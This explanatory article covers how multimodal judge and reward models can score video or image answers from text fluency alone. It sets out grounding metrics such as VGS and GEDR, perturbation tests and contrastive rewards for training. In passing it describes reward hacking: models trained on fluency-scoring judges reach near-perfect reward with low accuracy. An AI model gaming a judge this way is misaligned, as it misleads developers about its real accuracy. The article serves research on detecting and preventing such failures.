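# Training AI judges to use visual evidence by comparing their scores on intact and perturbed inputs

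## How a judge can score an answer without looking at the images

In machine learning, a judge is a model that scores or compares another model's outputs. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because many questions have no answer key that a simple program could check against. Some judges take images or video as well as text, and these can fail by giving a plausible score to an answer about a video while making almost no use of the video.

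### The judge's task

A video model receives a short video that pans across a dining room, along with the question "Are the chairs tucked into the table?" It answers "Yes, all of them" and writes out a reasoning trace, the steps that led to its answer: the table stands in the middle of the room, four chairs surround it, and nothing blocks the walkway, so the chairs must be tucked in. A judge then receives the frames, question, answer and trace, and returns a score from 0 to 10. Suppose one chair on the far side is actually half a metre from the table. The answer is wrong, and a judge that uses the frames should score it near 0, however sensible the trace sounds.

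Rubrics in use resemble this one. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, has a judge rate answers about videos from 1 to 5. It reserves the lowest score for answers that contradict the video or invent things, and tells the judge to rely only on what is visible. Other judges compare answers instead of scoring them. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), the judge gets frames from a set of video segments and two answers to the same question, and must pick one, with no ties allowed.

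A judge becomes a reward model once someone uses its scores for training, though benchmark papers apply the name to nearly any judge. *VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts reward models by their output. A discriminative reward model gives only a number, while a generative one writes a critique and then gives its score or verdict. An auditor can check whether the critique mentions a visual detail, such as the chair on the far side. But the critique does not prove that the model based its score on the frames, since a model can write "the video shows neatly arranged chairs" from the trace alone.

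### Why an ignored image matters most in training

*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) points out that judges now filter training data, select outputs and supply the reward used to train other models. In selection, for example, the video model writes eight answers to the question about the chairs, the judge scores all eight, and the user gets the top one. In *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026) raised a video model's accuracy on one test from 44.67% to 63.51% by letting their judge choose among eight candidates. These figures leave out questions where the candidates were all right or all wrong.

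A judge that ignores the frames does limited damage in filtering and selection. A bad filter lets some wrong answers into a dataset, and a bad selector picks the wrong candidate from an existing set. In training, the damage has no such limit, because the judged model changes in response to the score. If a tidy trace gets an 8 no matter where the chairs are, training pushes the model to produce tidy traces but not to get the chairs' positions right. Wrong answers also become harder to catch, because their traces become tidier too.

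Khanbayov and Kurban cite earlier work in which judges of reasoning steps in effect scored fluency, and models trained on those scores earned near-perfect reward with low accuracy. They expect the same result from judges that reward fluent reasoning with no basis in the image. The expectation is reasonable, but the earlier work used only text.

### The text shortcut

A judge that ignores the images can still score well because the text alone often indicates which answer is better. Developers train and test judges mostly on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one labeled by people or from an answer key. Khanbayov and Kurban note that the visually correct answer in such pairs is usually also the more fluent one. A judge that prefers good writing will therefore agree with the labels much of the time, and its accuracy won't show whether it used the images. Khanbayov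 and Kurban also show that a judge with any level of accuracy could respond no more to an image change that matters than to one that doesn't, so no leaderboard position can rule out this fault.

Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, give the fault a formal statement under the name visual grounding failure. Their judge receives a prompt and two responses, any of which may contain images, and produces scores $s$. In simplified notation, write $x$ for this whole input, $x_{\text{text}}$ for the same input with every image taken out, and $\pi_\theta(s \mid \cdot)$ for the probability that a judge with parameters $\theta$ assigns to each possible score given its input. The judge fails when its accuracy is above chance and

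$$\pi_\theta(s \mid x) \approx \pi_\theta(s \mid x_{\text{text}}).$$

The formula means that the spread of scores the judge would give is nearly the same with the images as without them. If the answer about the chairs gets an 8 with probability 0.70 when the frames are present and 0.69 when they are absent, the frames have almost no effect on the chance of that score. The definition also requires above-chance accuracy, which lets the failure go unnoticed. A judge that scored at random would satisfy the formula too, but its poor accuracy would expose it at once. The definition sets no threshold for "approximately", so anyone applying it has to choose one.

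Kumar and colleagues offer two explanations for the shortcut. First, fluency, length and formatting correlate with quality in the training data, so a judge can learn to score by them. Second, a model's attention to image tokens, the units into which it converts a picture, falls as it generates more text, and the score comes last. If the second explanation is right, the long critique that a generative reward model writes may make the problem worse.

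### How little the image adds to accuracy

The simplest test is to remove the image. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, did this with six general-purpose models acting as judges. Each judge picked the better of two answers to a question about an image, once with the image and once without it. The answer pairs came from two benchmarks with human preference labels, MLLM-as-a-Judge (7,756 pairs) and VL-RewardBench (1,247 pairs that several smaller models had found hard). The table shows accuracy in percent and the gain from the image (accuracy with it minus accuracy without it) in percentage points.

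| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, no image | With image | Gain | VL-RewardBench, no image | With image | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.46 | 66.45 | 0.99 | 57.92 | 61.12 | 3.20 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64.94 | 66.92 | 1.98 | 53.71 | 56.25 | 2.54 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 62.46 | 65.28 | 2.82 | 55.44 | 59.46 | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.32 | 56.21 | 2.89 | 42.63 | 44.76 | 2.13 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.96 | 58.95 | −1.01 | 46.31 | 48.83 | 2.52 |
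| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.48 | 65.35 | −0.13 | 54.13 | 56.01 | 1.88 |

The largest gain is about four points, and two judges did slightly better on MLLM-as-a-Judge with no image at all.

Zou and colleagues trace this to a preference for the more informative answer, meaning the one that adds more facts, explanation or context to a minimal reply. They had GPT-4o mark the more informative answer in each pair from the text alone, and human annotators agreed with 91% and 94% of its choices in samples of 100 pairs from each benchmark. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o as a judge was correct in 85.3% of pairs when the more informative answer was the right one, but in only 26.3%, far below chance, when it was not.

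The overall accuracy doesn't show this because the more informative answer is the right one in 68% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs. A judge that always chose the more informative answer, without looking at any images, would score 68% and beat all six judges in the table. When Zou and colleagues resampled the benchmark to make the two kinds of pair equally common, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%.

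Length explains only part of the effect. Zou and colleagues padded the shorter answers without adding information, until the two answers in each pair were within five words of each other. GPT-4o's gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 59.0 points to 44.6. An inability to read the image does not seem to be the cause either. In one case, the question was about the name of a park, which the image does not show. One answer stated that the name was not visible, while the other gave an invented name and claimed it was on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, yet the same model, given the question directly, replied that the image did not reveal it. Zou and colleagues support this point with worked cases rather than a count, but it suggests that judges are often able to check the image and don't, which matters for anyone planning to train one.

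Better prompting recovers some of that ability. Zou and colleagues had the judge correct both answers against the image, merge them into one reference text, and then compare the original answers with it. This took one extra pass through the model and raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge from 66.45% to 75.78%. The gap between the two kinds of pair was still 44.8 points, so the preference for informative answers largely remained.

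Zou and colleagues found many errors in the human labels and corrected them by hand before testing, so their accuracies are not directly comparable with published ones. They tested still images but not video. A net gain can also be small even when verdicts changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Removing the image increased the preference for informative answers by as much as 18.6 points, so the image did have some influence.

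How well a judge can score without the images also depends on the benchmark. Kumar and colleagues tested an untrained model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, on pairs from Multimodal RewardBench 2 with the right images, with images from other pairs and with a blank grey square. Its accuracy approached chance when the images were wrong or blank. Half of the test material concerned image editing, where the responses are themselves images, so the judge has little text to use as a shortcut there. The risk of such shortcuts is greatest when the judge receives long written answers, as it does for most questions about video.

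### How accurate judges of video answers are

In 2026, Wei and colleagues built a test of this kind, the Video Understanding Reward Bench (VURB). It contains 2,100 pairs of answers to questions about 440 videos. Every answer comes with a reasoning trace, and the traces average 1,143 tokens (words or pieces of words). In each pair, one trace ends in the right answer and the other in a wrong one. Wei and colleagues paired only responses that differed in length by less than 25%, and three annotators removed pairs in which the reasoning did not support the answer.

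OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 62.9%. Wei and colleagues trained two judges from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 52.4% before training. The discriminative judge, VideoDRM, reached 63.8%, and the generative judge, VideoGRM, reached 59.3%.

The counting rule makes these figures hard to compare. Judges that compare two answers vote eight times on each pair, with the order of the answers swapped at random. A pair counts as correct only if the right answer wins more votes than the wrong one, so a four–four tie is a miss. A judge that voted at random would tie on 27% of the pairs and score about 36%, not the 50% that Wei and colleagues give as the random baseline. For discriminative models, which score each answer separately, 50% is the right figure. VideoDRM's lead of 0.9 points over GPT-5.2 therefore means little. The rule also explains the odd result at the bottom of the table, where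 Flex-Judge, which learned to judge from text alone, scored 37.3%, roughly what random voting would give.

Scores on the older VideoRewardBench have risen somewhat. When Zhang and colleagues released it in 2025, with 1,563 pairs, the best of 28 reward models, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 63.6%. In April 2026, *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reported 68.2% for GPT-5 and 67.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged over the benchmark's five categories. Choosing the best of four video answers was harder, and no judge tested scored above 50.7%, where chance is 25%.

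Small differences between scores from different papers are not very reliable, however. On the same five-category average, the judge R1-Reward scored 38.4% in the 2025 paper and 61.2% in the 2026 one, while LLaVA-Critic-7B scored 56.9% in the first and 14.7% in the second. Differences this large must come largely from how each team ran the judge.

These accuracies don't measure how much the video contributed. For three of the five categories, Zhang and colleagues removed questions that a strong model could answer without the video. That was a sensible precaution, but a judge also gets two finished answers, and their wording may indicate which is better. Varying the number of frames provides better evidence. LLaVA-Critic-72B's accuracy rose from 52.0% with one frame to 63.0% with 64, while that of another judge, MM-RLHF-Reward, barely changed. Some judges evidently use the footage, though not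 necessarily the order of its frames. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), nine reward models scored only 43% to 61% on pairs testing shuffled frames, excluding ties.

### Why rewarding the right score is not enough

Developers increasingly train generative reward models by reinforcement learning, and often by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The method samples several outputs for one input, gives each a reward, and compares that reward with the average of the group. For output $i$ with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

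$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely, in proportion to its size. Some versions differ in detail; Kumar and colleagues subtract the mean and leave out the division.

VideoGRM learned this way, from four outputs per input, with a reward of 1 for picking the right answer and 0 otherwise. The same scheme carries over to the dining room. The answer "Yes, all of them" is wrong, so let a score below 5 earn a reward of 1 and any other score earn 0. The judge produces four outputs:

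| Output | Critique | Score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Points to the chair on the far side, away from the table | 1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | Calls "must be tucked in" a guess; mentions nothing in the frames | 2 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | Objects that a sofa hides the table; the video contains no sofa | 3 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | Praises the clear steps of the trace | 9 | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} \approx 0.43$, so the advantage is $(1 - 0.75)/0.43 \approx 0.58$ for each of the first three outputs and $(0 - 0.75)/0.43 \approx -1.73$ for the last. If all four outputs had earned the same reward, every advantage would have been zero and the judge would have learned nothing from this video. Only output 1 is based on what the video shows, yet training reinforces outputs 2 and 3 just as strongly. When the text alone is enough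 to predict the right verdict, this reward gives the judge no incentive to use the frames.

A contrastive reward gives the judge a reason to use the images by running it twice, once on the intact input and once on a perturbed version. A perturbation is a deliberate change to the frames, the image, the answer or the reasoning trace, such as shuffling the frames or masking the table. The judge earns an extra reward, called the contrastive bonus, if it scores the intact version differently from the perturbed one, or more accurately. With the table masked, the objection in output 2 and its score would not change, so it would earn no bonus. Output 1 depends on a chair that the mask hides, so its score could change.

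## Measuring whether a judge uses the images before training it

Before training a judge with a contrastive bonus, a developer needs to measure how much the judge already uses its images, so that any improvement can be detected afterwards. A direct way to do this is to change what the image shows, keep the text the same, and see whether the verdict changes. Khanbayov and Kurban built a procedure for this, called GroundJudge, and found that its most obvious result is easy to misread.

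### The GroundJudge procedure

Suppose a question asks for the value of the March bar in a chart, and the bar stands at 40. GroundJudge turns this into a test in four steps:

1. Obtain a reasoning trace that reads the bar correctly, and check its answer against the dataset's answer key. This is the clean trace.
2. Copy the trace and change one visual claim, so that it now reads the bar as 60. The rest of the text must stay fluent and fit the new value, so that only the image reveals the error. This is the false trace.
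3. Prepare four more versions of the image: a re-encoded copy with the same content, a blank image, a mismatched image from another question, and an edited chart in which the March bar really does stand at 60.
4. Have the judge score the traces with each image, using the same prompt throughout. A score above a set threshold counts as accepting the trace, and a lower one as rejecting it.

The chart edit is truth-changing because it makes the false trace true. A judge that reads the bar should switch from rejecting that trace to accepting it. Re-encoding is harmless, so the verdict should not change.

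### The two scores

Write $J(x, r)$ for the judge's verdict on trace $r$ with image $x$, and $s(x, r)$ for the score behind it. Let $T$ be the clean trace and $F$ the false one, and let $x$, $x^{+}$ and $\tilde{x}$ be the intact, re-encoded and edited images. The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) uses only the false trace:

$$\text{VGS} = \underbrace{\Pr[J(\tilde{x}, F) \neq J(x, F)]}_{\Delta_{\text{edit}}} - \underbrace{\Pr[J(x^{+}, F) \neq J(x, F)]}_{\Delta_{\text{harmless}}}$$

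The first term is how often the verdict flips when the edit makes the trace true. The second is how often it flips when nothing relevant has changed. A judge that ignores images gets 0 and a perfect judge gets 1. VGS does not measure correctness, so a judge that always gave the wrong verdict would also get 1.

The grounded-error detection rate (GEDR) needs no edited image. It is how often the judge scores the clean trace above the false one when it sees the intact image:

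$$\text{GEDR} = \Pr[s(x, T) > s(x, F)]$$

Here is an invented set of results for ten charts:

| Charts | Clean trace scores higher on the intact image? | False trace, intact image | False trace, re-encoded image | False trace, edited image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Yes | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| 5 | Yes | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 6–8 | Yes | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 9–10 | No (equal scores) | Reject | Reject | Reject |

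The clean trace scores higher on eight of the ten charts, so GEDR is 0.8. The edit flips the verdict on charts 1 to 5, a rate of 0.5, and the re-encoding flips it only on chart 5, a rate of 0.1. VGS is therefore 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

### Why a low VGS is ambiguous

On charts 6 to 8, the judge could tell the clean trace from the false one, but it still rejected the false trace after the edit made it true. A judge that ignored the images would have done the same, and VGS alone cannot distinguish between the two judges.

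Khanbayov and Kurban explain this using a judge's reading, meaning the value (such as 40 or 60) that its verdict relies on. An edit may leave the reading at 40 because the judge did not perceive the taller bar, or because it perceived the bar but gave more weight to the value it predicted from the text. Researchers disagree about which happens more often, but the effect on VGS is the same. An edit that does not change the reading gives no basis for a different verdict, so VGS cannot exceed the share of edits that change the reading. A VGS of 0.1 could therefore be due to the edits as much as to the judge. The same limit applies to any training reward that depends on verdicts changing under truth-changing image edits.

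### Separating the two explanations

GEDR makes it possible to estimate how many edits the judge missed. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of intact images that the judge reads correctly, and $\pi_2$ the share of edited images that it reads correctly. The derivation needs three assumptions:

- The image affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading agrees with the claim in the trace. Any randomness in the judge is the same for every version of the image.
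- The clean and false traces are equally plausible as text, and the judge scores both by the same rule.
- When the judge misreads the intact image, it never lands on the false value. It may read the March bar as 35 or 45, but not as 60.

With the intact image, the judge then scores the clean trace higher exactly when it reads the bar as 40, so GEDR equals $\pi_1$. It rejects the false trace on every intact image, because it never reads 60 there. After the edit, it accepts the false trace exactly when it reads the bar as 60, so $\Delta_{\text{edit}}$ equals $\pi_2$. Since VGS is $\Delta_{\text{edit}} - \Delta_{\text{harmless}}$, it follows that

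$$\pi_1 - \pi_2 = \text{GEDR} - \Delta_{\text{edit}} = \text{GEDR} - \text{VGS} - \Delta_{\text{harmless}}.$$

This difference is the missed-edit rate. In the invented example it is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, which matches charts 6 to 8. It is a net rate, because any charts the judge misread when intact but read correctly when edited would cancel out some of the missed edits, and the true miss rate would be higher than the difference. The formula also implies that VGS should not exceed GEDR unless editing makes the detail easier to read.

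The third assumption fails for yes/no attributes, such as whether a chair is tucked in, because a judge that misreads the intact image can only see the false value. Suppose a judge reads 80% of intact images and 80% of edited images correctly, with independent errors. Its verdict on the false trace flips when it reads both images correctly (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both incorrectly (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so the flip rate is 0.68. The formula then gives a missed-edit rate of 0.80 − 0.68 = 0.12, even though the judge reads edited images as accurately as intact ones.

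The second assumption is harder to satisfy than it sounds. Khanbayov and Kurban used ScienceQA questions that show a map of the United States with one state highlighted and ask about that state's capital. In their first version, the trace named the state, so a judge could spot a wrong capital from general knowledge. They removed the name from the trace, but the question still contained it. They removed it there too, and found that the false capital was usually missing from the multiple-choice options. Until they fixed all three problems, judges with no image detected nearly every error. The fixes cut the usable questions from 48 to 22.

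A judge that ignored the images and chose between the two traces at random would have a GEDR of 0.5 and a VGS of 0, and the formula would give it a missed-edit rate of just 0.5. The missed-edit rate is therefore meaningful only when GEDR is clearly above the rate the judge reaches without any image.

### What the audit found

Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on 100 questions from ChartQA, 104 from HallusionBench, 16 from MathVista and 22 from ScienceQA. They base their main conclusions on ChartQA and HallusionBench, the two larger datasets. Human reviewers checked 50 edits from each of these two and found all of them valid. They excluded a fifth dataset, GQA, which contains ordinary photographs, because only 70% of its edits were valid after seven rounds of fixes, below the required 95%. Redrawing a bar in a chart is much easier than editing a photograph so that a false claim becomes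 true, and video is unlikely to be easier to edit than photographs.

The table shows the results for ChartQA, the only large dataset where the third assumption can hold (it can't for HallusionBench, because the answers are yes/no). The missed-edit rates follow from the formula above. The last two columns are unweighted means over the four datasets, so the 16 MathVista questions count as much as the 100 from ChartQA.

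| Judge | ChartQA VGS | ChartQA GEDR | ChartQA missed-edit rate | Mean VGS | Mean GEDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.38 | 0.48 | −0.02 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
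| InternVL3-8B | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.48 | −0.01 | 0.48 |

VGS was no higher than GEDR in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL on MathVista, where VGS was 0.44 and GEDR was 0.38 on 16 questions, a difference well within the noise. On the two large datasets, VGS was lower in all 18 combinations, by 0.32 on average. This ordering is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge that ignores images and guesses would satisfy it too.

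The flip rates are more convincing. On average, the truth-changing edits flipped 41% of verdicts and the re-encoding flipped under 4%. Judges might have reacted to marks left by the editing tool instead of the new content. To check, Khanbayov and Kurban used the same tool to edit an irrelevant part of the image and treated that edit as the harmless change. For the eight judges with tabulated results, VGS changed by only 0.025 on average.

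Dividing $\pi_2$ by $\pi_1$ gives the share of readable details for which the edit also affected the verdict. The median was 0.54 on the two large datasets and 0.60 over all four. The 0.54 includes yes/no questions from HallusionBench, for which the formula does not hold. On ChartQA alone, the published figures give a median of about 0.60. By either figure, the typical judge in this audit acted on little more than half of the edits it should have been able to read.

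#### Low scores that were false alarms

An auditor who discarded every judge with a VGS below 0.20 would, in six of the 36 combinations, discard a judge whose GEDR was above 0.5. A judge could not exceed 0.5 without the image if the two traces were truly matched, so Khanbayov and Kurban count all six as false alarms. Four of them seem doubtful, because their GEDRs are between 0.51 and 0.58 with no confidence intervals, and one judge reached 0.64 on ScienceQA with no image. The two with GEDRs above 0.64 are Claude-Sonnet-4.5 on HallusionBench (VGS 0.19, GEDR 0.71) and Llama-3.2-Vision on ScienceQA.

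In the audit, the Llama judge scored the clean trace above the false one on all 22 maps, for a GEDR of 1.00, but none of its verdicts flipped after the edit, for a VGS of 0.00. The threshold for accepting a trace partly explains this. Llama's mean score differed by 1.7 points between the original and edited maps, but the scores stayed on the same side of the threshold. When Khanbayov and Kurban had the judges state what the image showed, Llama's reading accuracy differed from its GEDR by 0.86. The result is therefore good evidence that a VGS of zero does not prove a judge ignores the image, but poor evidence of how well Llama reads maps.

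For a judge that will supply a training reward, the threshold is a real drawback, since training uses the score and not the verdict. Khanbayov and Kurban also define a graded version that avoids it:

$$\text{VGS}_s = \mathbb{E}[s(\tilde{x}, F) - s(x, F)] - \mathbb{E}\big[\,|s(x^{+}, F) - s(x, F)|\,\big]$$

The scores run from 0 to 1 after rescaling. The first term is positive when the judge raises its score for a trace that has become true, and the second subtracts any shift in its score under the harmless change. The reported version is binary because the graded one depends on how each judge spreads its scores. This dependence matters less to a developer comparing one judge before and after training.

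#### Newer judges and null results

Gemini-3.5-Flash, the newest of the nine judges, had the highest VGS and GEDR, and both were 1.00 on ScienceQA. This is consistent with judges missing fewer edits as they get better at reading images, but one newer model is weak evidence for a trend.

Two other experiments did not turn out as Khanbayov and Kurban had hoped. If judges miss edits because the changes are hard to see, they should catch larger edits more often. Khanbayov and Kurban tested this with 511 edited charts and four open-weight judges. Three of the judges did not catch larger edits more often, and the fourth's detection rate barely changed with edit size. The cause of the missed edits remains unresolved.

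They also tested whether VGS and GEDR predict how often a judge picks a visually wrong trace from several candidates. On ChartQA, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 did so 11% of the time and Llama-3.2-Vision 71%. VisualPRM-8B, which had the second-highest mean VGS, did so 42% of the time. VGS did not predict these error rates. Higher GEDR was associated with more errors on ChartQA and fewer on ScienceQA, but neither correlation was significant with only eight judges. The audit therefore provides no evidence that a judge with a better VGS or GEDR is better at selecting traces, and they did not test whether such a judge is a better reward model.

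Khanbayov and Kurban noticed that VGS was lower than GEDR before they derived the formula that predicts this. To test the prediction, they wrote it down before running a tenth judge, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. It held on all four datasets, including ChartQA (VGS 0.04, GEDR 0.21) and HallusionBench (0.31 and 0.45). This is a fair but undemanding test of the theory. The low GEDR on ChartQA means that the judge rarely separated the two traces, so its low VGS there has little to do with missed edits.

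### Why blanking the image is not enough

Blanking the image is a simpler test, but it measures whether the judge reacts to having an image rather than whether it uses what the image shows. On ChartQA, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 changed 95% of its verdicts when the image was blanked, yet its VGS was 0.04 and its GEDR 0.21. A cautious judge may reject everything it cannot check, which flips many verdicts even if the judge doesn't read charts carefully.

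Averaged over the four datasets, the proprietary judges in the audit changed 77% of their verdicts for a blank image and 57% for a mismatched one. The four general-purpose open-weight judges changed fewer for a blank image (24%) than for a mismatched one (41%). The order can also differ between tests of the same judge. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) had 26 models give scores from 1 to 10 and measured how far each score fell as a share of the largest possible fall. With reasoning on, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 lowered its scores by 56% of the possible amount for a black image and by 91% for an unrelated one. In GroundJudge, the same model had reacted far more to the blank image. The two tests differ in questions, prompts and measure, and any of these could explain the reversal.

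Reacting to a mismatched image does not prove much either. A judge can notice that a photograph of a dog is unrelated to a question about a chart and still be unable to read the chart.

An image can change verdicts even when it should have no influence. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) had 13 models label whether a phrase in a sentence was figurative or literal, and told them to ignore the accompanying image. An image that matched the sentence's meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. When the two images led to different labels, the difference was in the direction of the misleading image only 37% of the time. The models were labeling phrases rather than scoring answers, but the result shows why a changed verdict alone isn't evidence that a judge used the image's content.

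A blank image is still useful if the developer looks at right and wrong answers separately. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, do this with a standard measure of discrimination:

$$d' = z(\text{rejection rate for wrong answers}) - z(\text{rejection rate for right answers})$$

Here $z$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Suppose a judge rejects 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones when it has the image. Its $d'$ is then about 1.37. With a blank image it rejects 90% of both, and $d'$ falls to 0. The drop in $d'$ shows that the image helped the judge tell right from wrong, whereas a count of changed verdicts would mostly reflect the judge becoming stricter. Cai and colleagues ran 11 judges under four conditions, with and without various explanations attached to the answers. Blanking the image lowered $d'$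 in 40 of the 44 cases, so the images usually helped these judges.

The explanations still did harm by making the judges more lenient towards both wrong and right answers. Across 14 judges, adding a plausible justification to the same wrong answers cut the average rejection rate from 42.4% to 29.7%. Explanations also cut the rejection rate for right answers, from 23.3% to 12.6%, and $d'$ showed no clear change on average. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so it barely reflected the change. The judges discussed here receive a reasoning trace with every answer, so this leniency is part of their baseline.

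### Checking how much the judge changes by itself

All of these tests measure the image's effect as a difference between verdicts, but many judges give different verdicts when run twice on the same input. Khanbayov and Kurban ran each condition only once, so they cannot separate this variation from the effect of re-encoding.

AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability*, dealt with the problem in a study of video. They tested a system that answers questions about long videos and does not judge answers, but their method carries over. The system retrieves frames, has a model describe them in words, and answers from the descriptions. For each question they kept the original answer and reran the later steps in two ways:

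- In the sham replay, the system received the same intact frames again.
- In the destroy replay, it received the same frames after phase randomization, which scrambles shapes and objects but preserves how much coarse and fine pattern each frame contains.

They ran each replay three times on each of 1,258 questions and repeated the whole experiment three times. The answer changed in 63.9% of destroy replays and 34.6% of sham replays, so destroying the frames added 29.3 percentage points. Without the sham replay, they would have attributed the full 63.9% to the missing visual content, more than double the actual effect. Rerunning only the final answering step changed 17.7% of answers, so much of the variation came from describing the frames again.

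The average effect was almost the same in all three experiments, but the results for single questions were much less reliable. If $\delta_d$ and $\delta_s$ are the rates at which the answer to a question changes under the destroy and sham replays, and each replay runs $k$ times, the variance of the measured difference is

$$\frac{\delta_d(1 - \delta_d) + \delta_s(1 - \delta_s)}{k}.$$

At the average rates, the standard deviation with $k = 3$ is about 0.39, which is larger than the average effect of 0.29. With ten replays it is still about 0.21. Scores for the same question in different runs correlated at only 0.55 to 0.59. A contrastive bonus that compares one output on the intact input with one on the perturbed input will have the same problem.

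The difference between the replays was also a poor indicator of whether the system had found the right footage. When a question for which it had retrieved frames from the correct part of the video was paired with one for which it hadn't, the first scored higher only 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. Destroying the frames is closer to blanking an image than to making a truth-changing edit. It can show that the answers depend on the frames, but not that the system read them correctly.

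### What to measure before training

A developer should take at least five measurements on the kind of material the judge will see in training. Around 100 examples give an estimate of VGS to within about 0.1 either way, while with 16 the uncertainty can be 0.25.

1. Run the judge at least three times on the same intact inputs, and record how often the verdict changes and how far the score moves. Smaller effects than this in later tests mean little unless they hold up as averages over many examples.
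2. Have the judge score clean and false traces without any image. If it prefers the clean trace clearly more than half the time, the text gives the error away and the false traces need rewriting.
3. Score the same traces with the intact images to get GEDR. If only one test is affordable, it should be this one together with its no-image baseline, because it needs no edited images and uses the kind of image that the judge will actually receive. If GEDR is no better than the baseline, ask the judge directly what the image shows, to find out whether it can read the detail at all.
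4. Edit some of the images so that the false claim becomes true, and compute VGS, with an irrelevant edit by the same tool as the harmless change. Keep the raw scores as well as the verdicts. For video, where such edits are hard to make, destroyed frames with a sham replay are a weaker substitute.
5. Record the rejection rates for right and wrong answers separately, both with and without the reasoning trace. A judge that rejects far fewer wrong answers once it sees the trace will reward persuasive writing from the first day of training.

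## Choosing perturbations that should change the score

A contrastive bonus is fair only if the perturbation changes the correct score. Shuffling the frames of the dining-room video leaves the chair on the far side half a metre from the table, so the judge should keep its score. A bonus for changing that score would teach the judge to react to shuffled frames instead of the position of the chairs.

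Developers can easily choose perturbations that don't suit the question. In *EQA-RM*, Chen, Tan and Chen (2025) trained a judge of answers about household videos using shuffled frames, randomly masked patches and jumbled reasoning steps. They did not match the perturbation to the question, and they acknowledge that a fixed set may miss subtler failures.

### What the correct score becomes

Suppose a man in a video picks up a cup, puts it down and then picks up a book. The question is "Which did he pick up first?", and the answer "the cup" deserves a 10. If someone swaps the two halves of the video, "the cup" becomes wrong and its score should drop to, say, 2.

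Blanking the frames doesn't change whether the answer is true, but the judge can no longer check it, so the score should be the average that the text alone would justify. Suppose that, with the frames intact, a right answer scores 10 and a wrong one scores 2. If answers that read like this one are right 60% of the time, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. Blanking the frames should therefore lower the right answer's score from 10 to 6.8 and raise the score of a wrong answer that reads equally well from 2 to 6.8. A reward for lowering every score when evidence is removed would give the judge the wrong incentive on wrong answers.

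A developer may prefer a stricter rule that gives a low score to any claim the frames don't support. Either rule can work, as long as the judge's prompt states it and the training labels follow it.

### Changing the order of the frames

Shuffling removes the order of events and most of the motion but leaves every object, colour and position in place. The seven question types in *EQA-RM* cover matters such as an object's identity, location, state and function. None is about a sequence of events, so shuffling should almost never change whether an answer is right.

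Shuffling the frames can, however, make parts of the reasoning trace wrong. In one trace from the paper, where the task is to find a black backpack, the trace describes a patterned cushion and a red bag in "the first few frames" and then the camera's movement across the room. After a shuffle, the cushion may appear last. The judge's rubric gives 60% of the weight to the answer and 40% to the trace, so a small drop in score might be fair, but it would be unrelated to where the backpack is.

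Even a question about order may still be answerable after the frames are shuffled. If one frame shows the man holding the cup and another shows him holding the book, a random shuffle keeps those two frames in their original order half the time. The content of the frames can also reveal the order. If he were still holding the cup when he picked up the book, one frame would show him holding only the cup and another would show him holding both, so a viewer could work out the order however the frames were arranged.

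In *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, Rahman (2026) measured which questions depend on frame order by comparing accuracy on the full video with accuracy on shuffled frames and on the first frame repeated throughout. The questions came from TempCompass, which has 1,580 multiple-choice questions about 410 videos. The table shows the loss in accuracy, in percentage points, for two families of video models.

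| Question about | One frame repeated, Molmo2 | One frame repeated, Qwen3-VL | Frames shuffled, Molmo2 | Frames shuffled, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in an attribute, such as colour | 46 | 52 | 37 | 37 |
| Order of events | 29 | 21 | 33 | 30 |
| Direction of movement | 17 | 19 | 14 | 12 |
| Speed | 11 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
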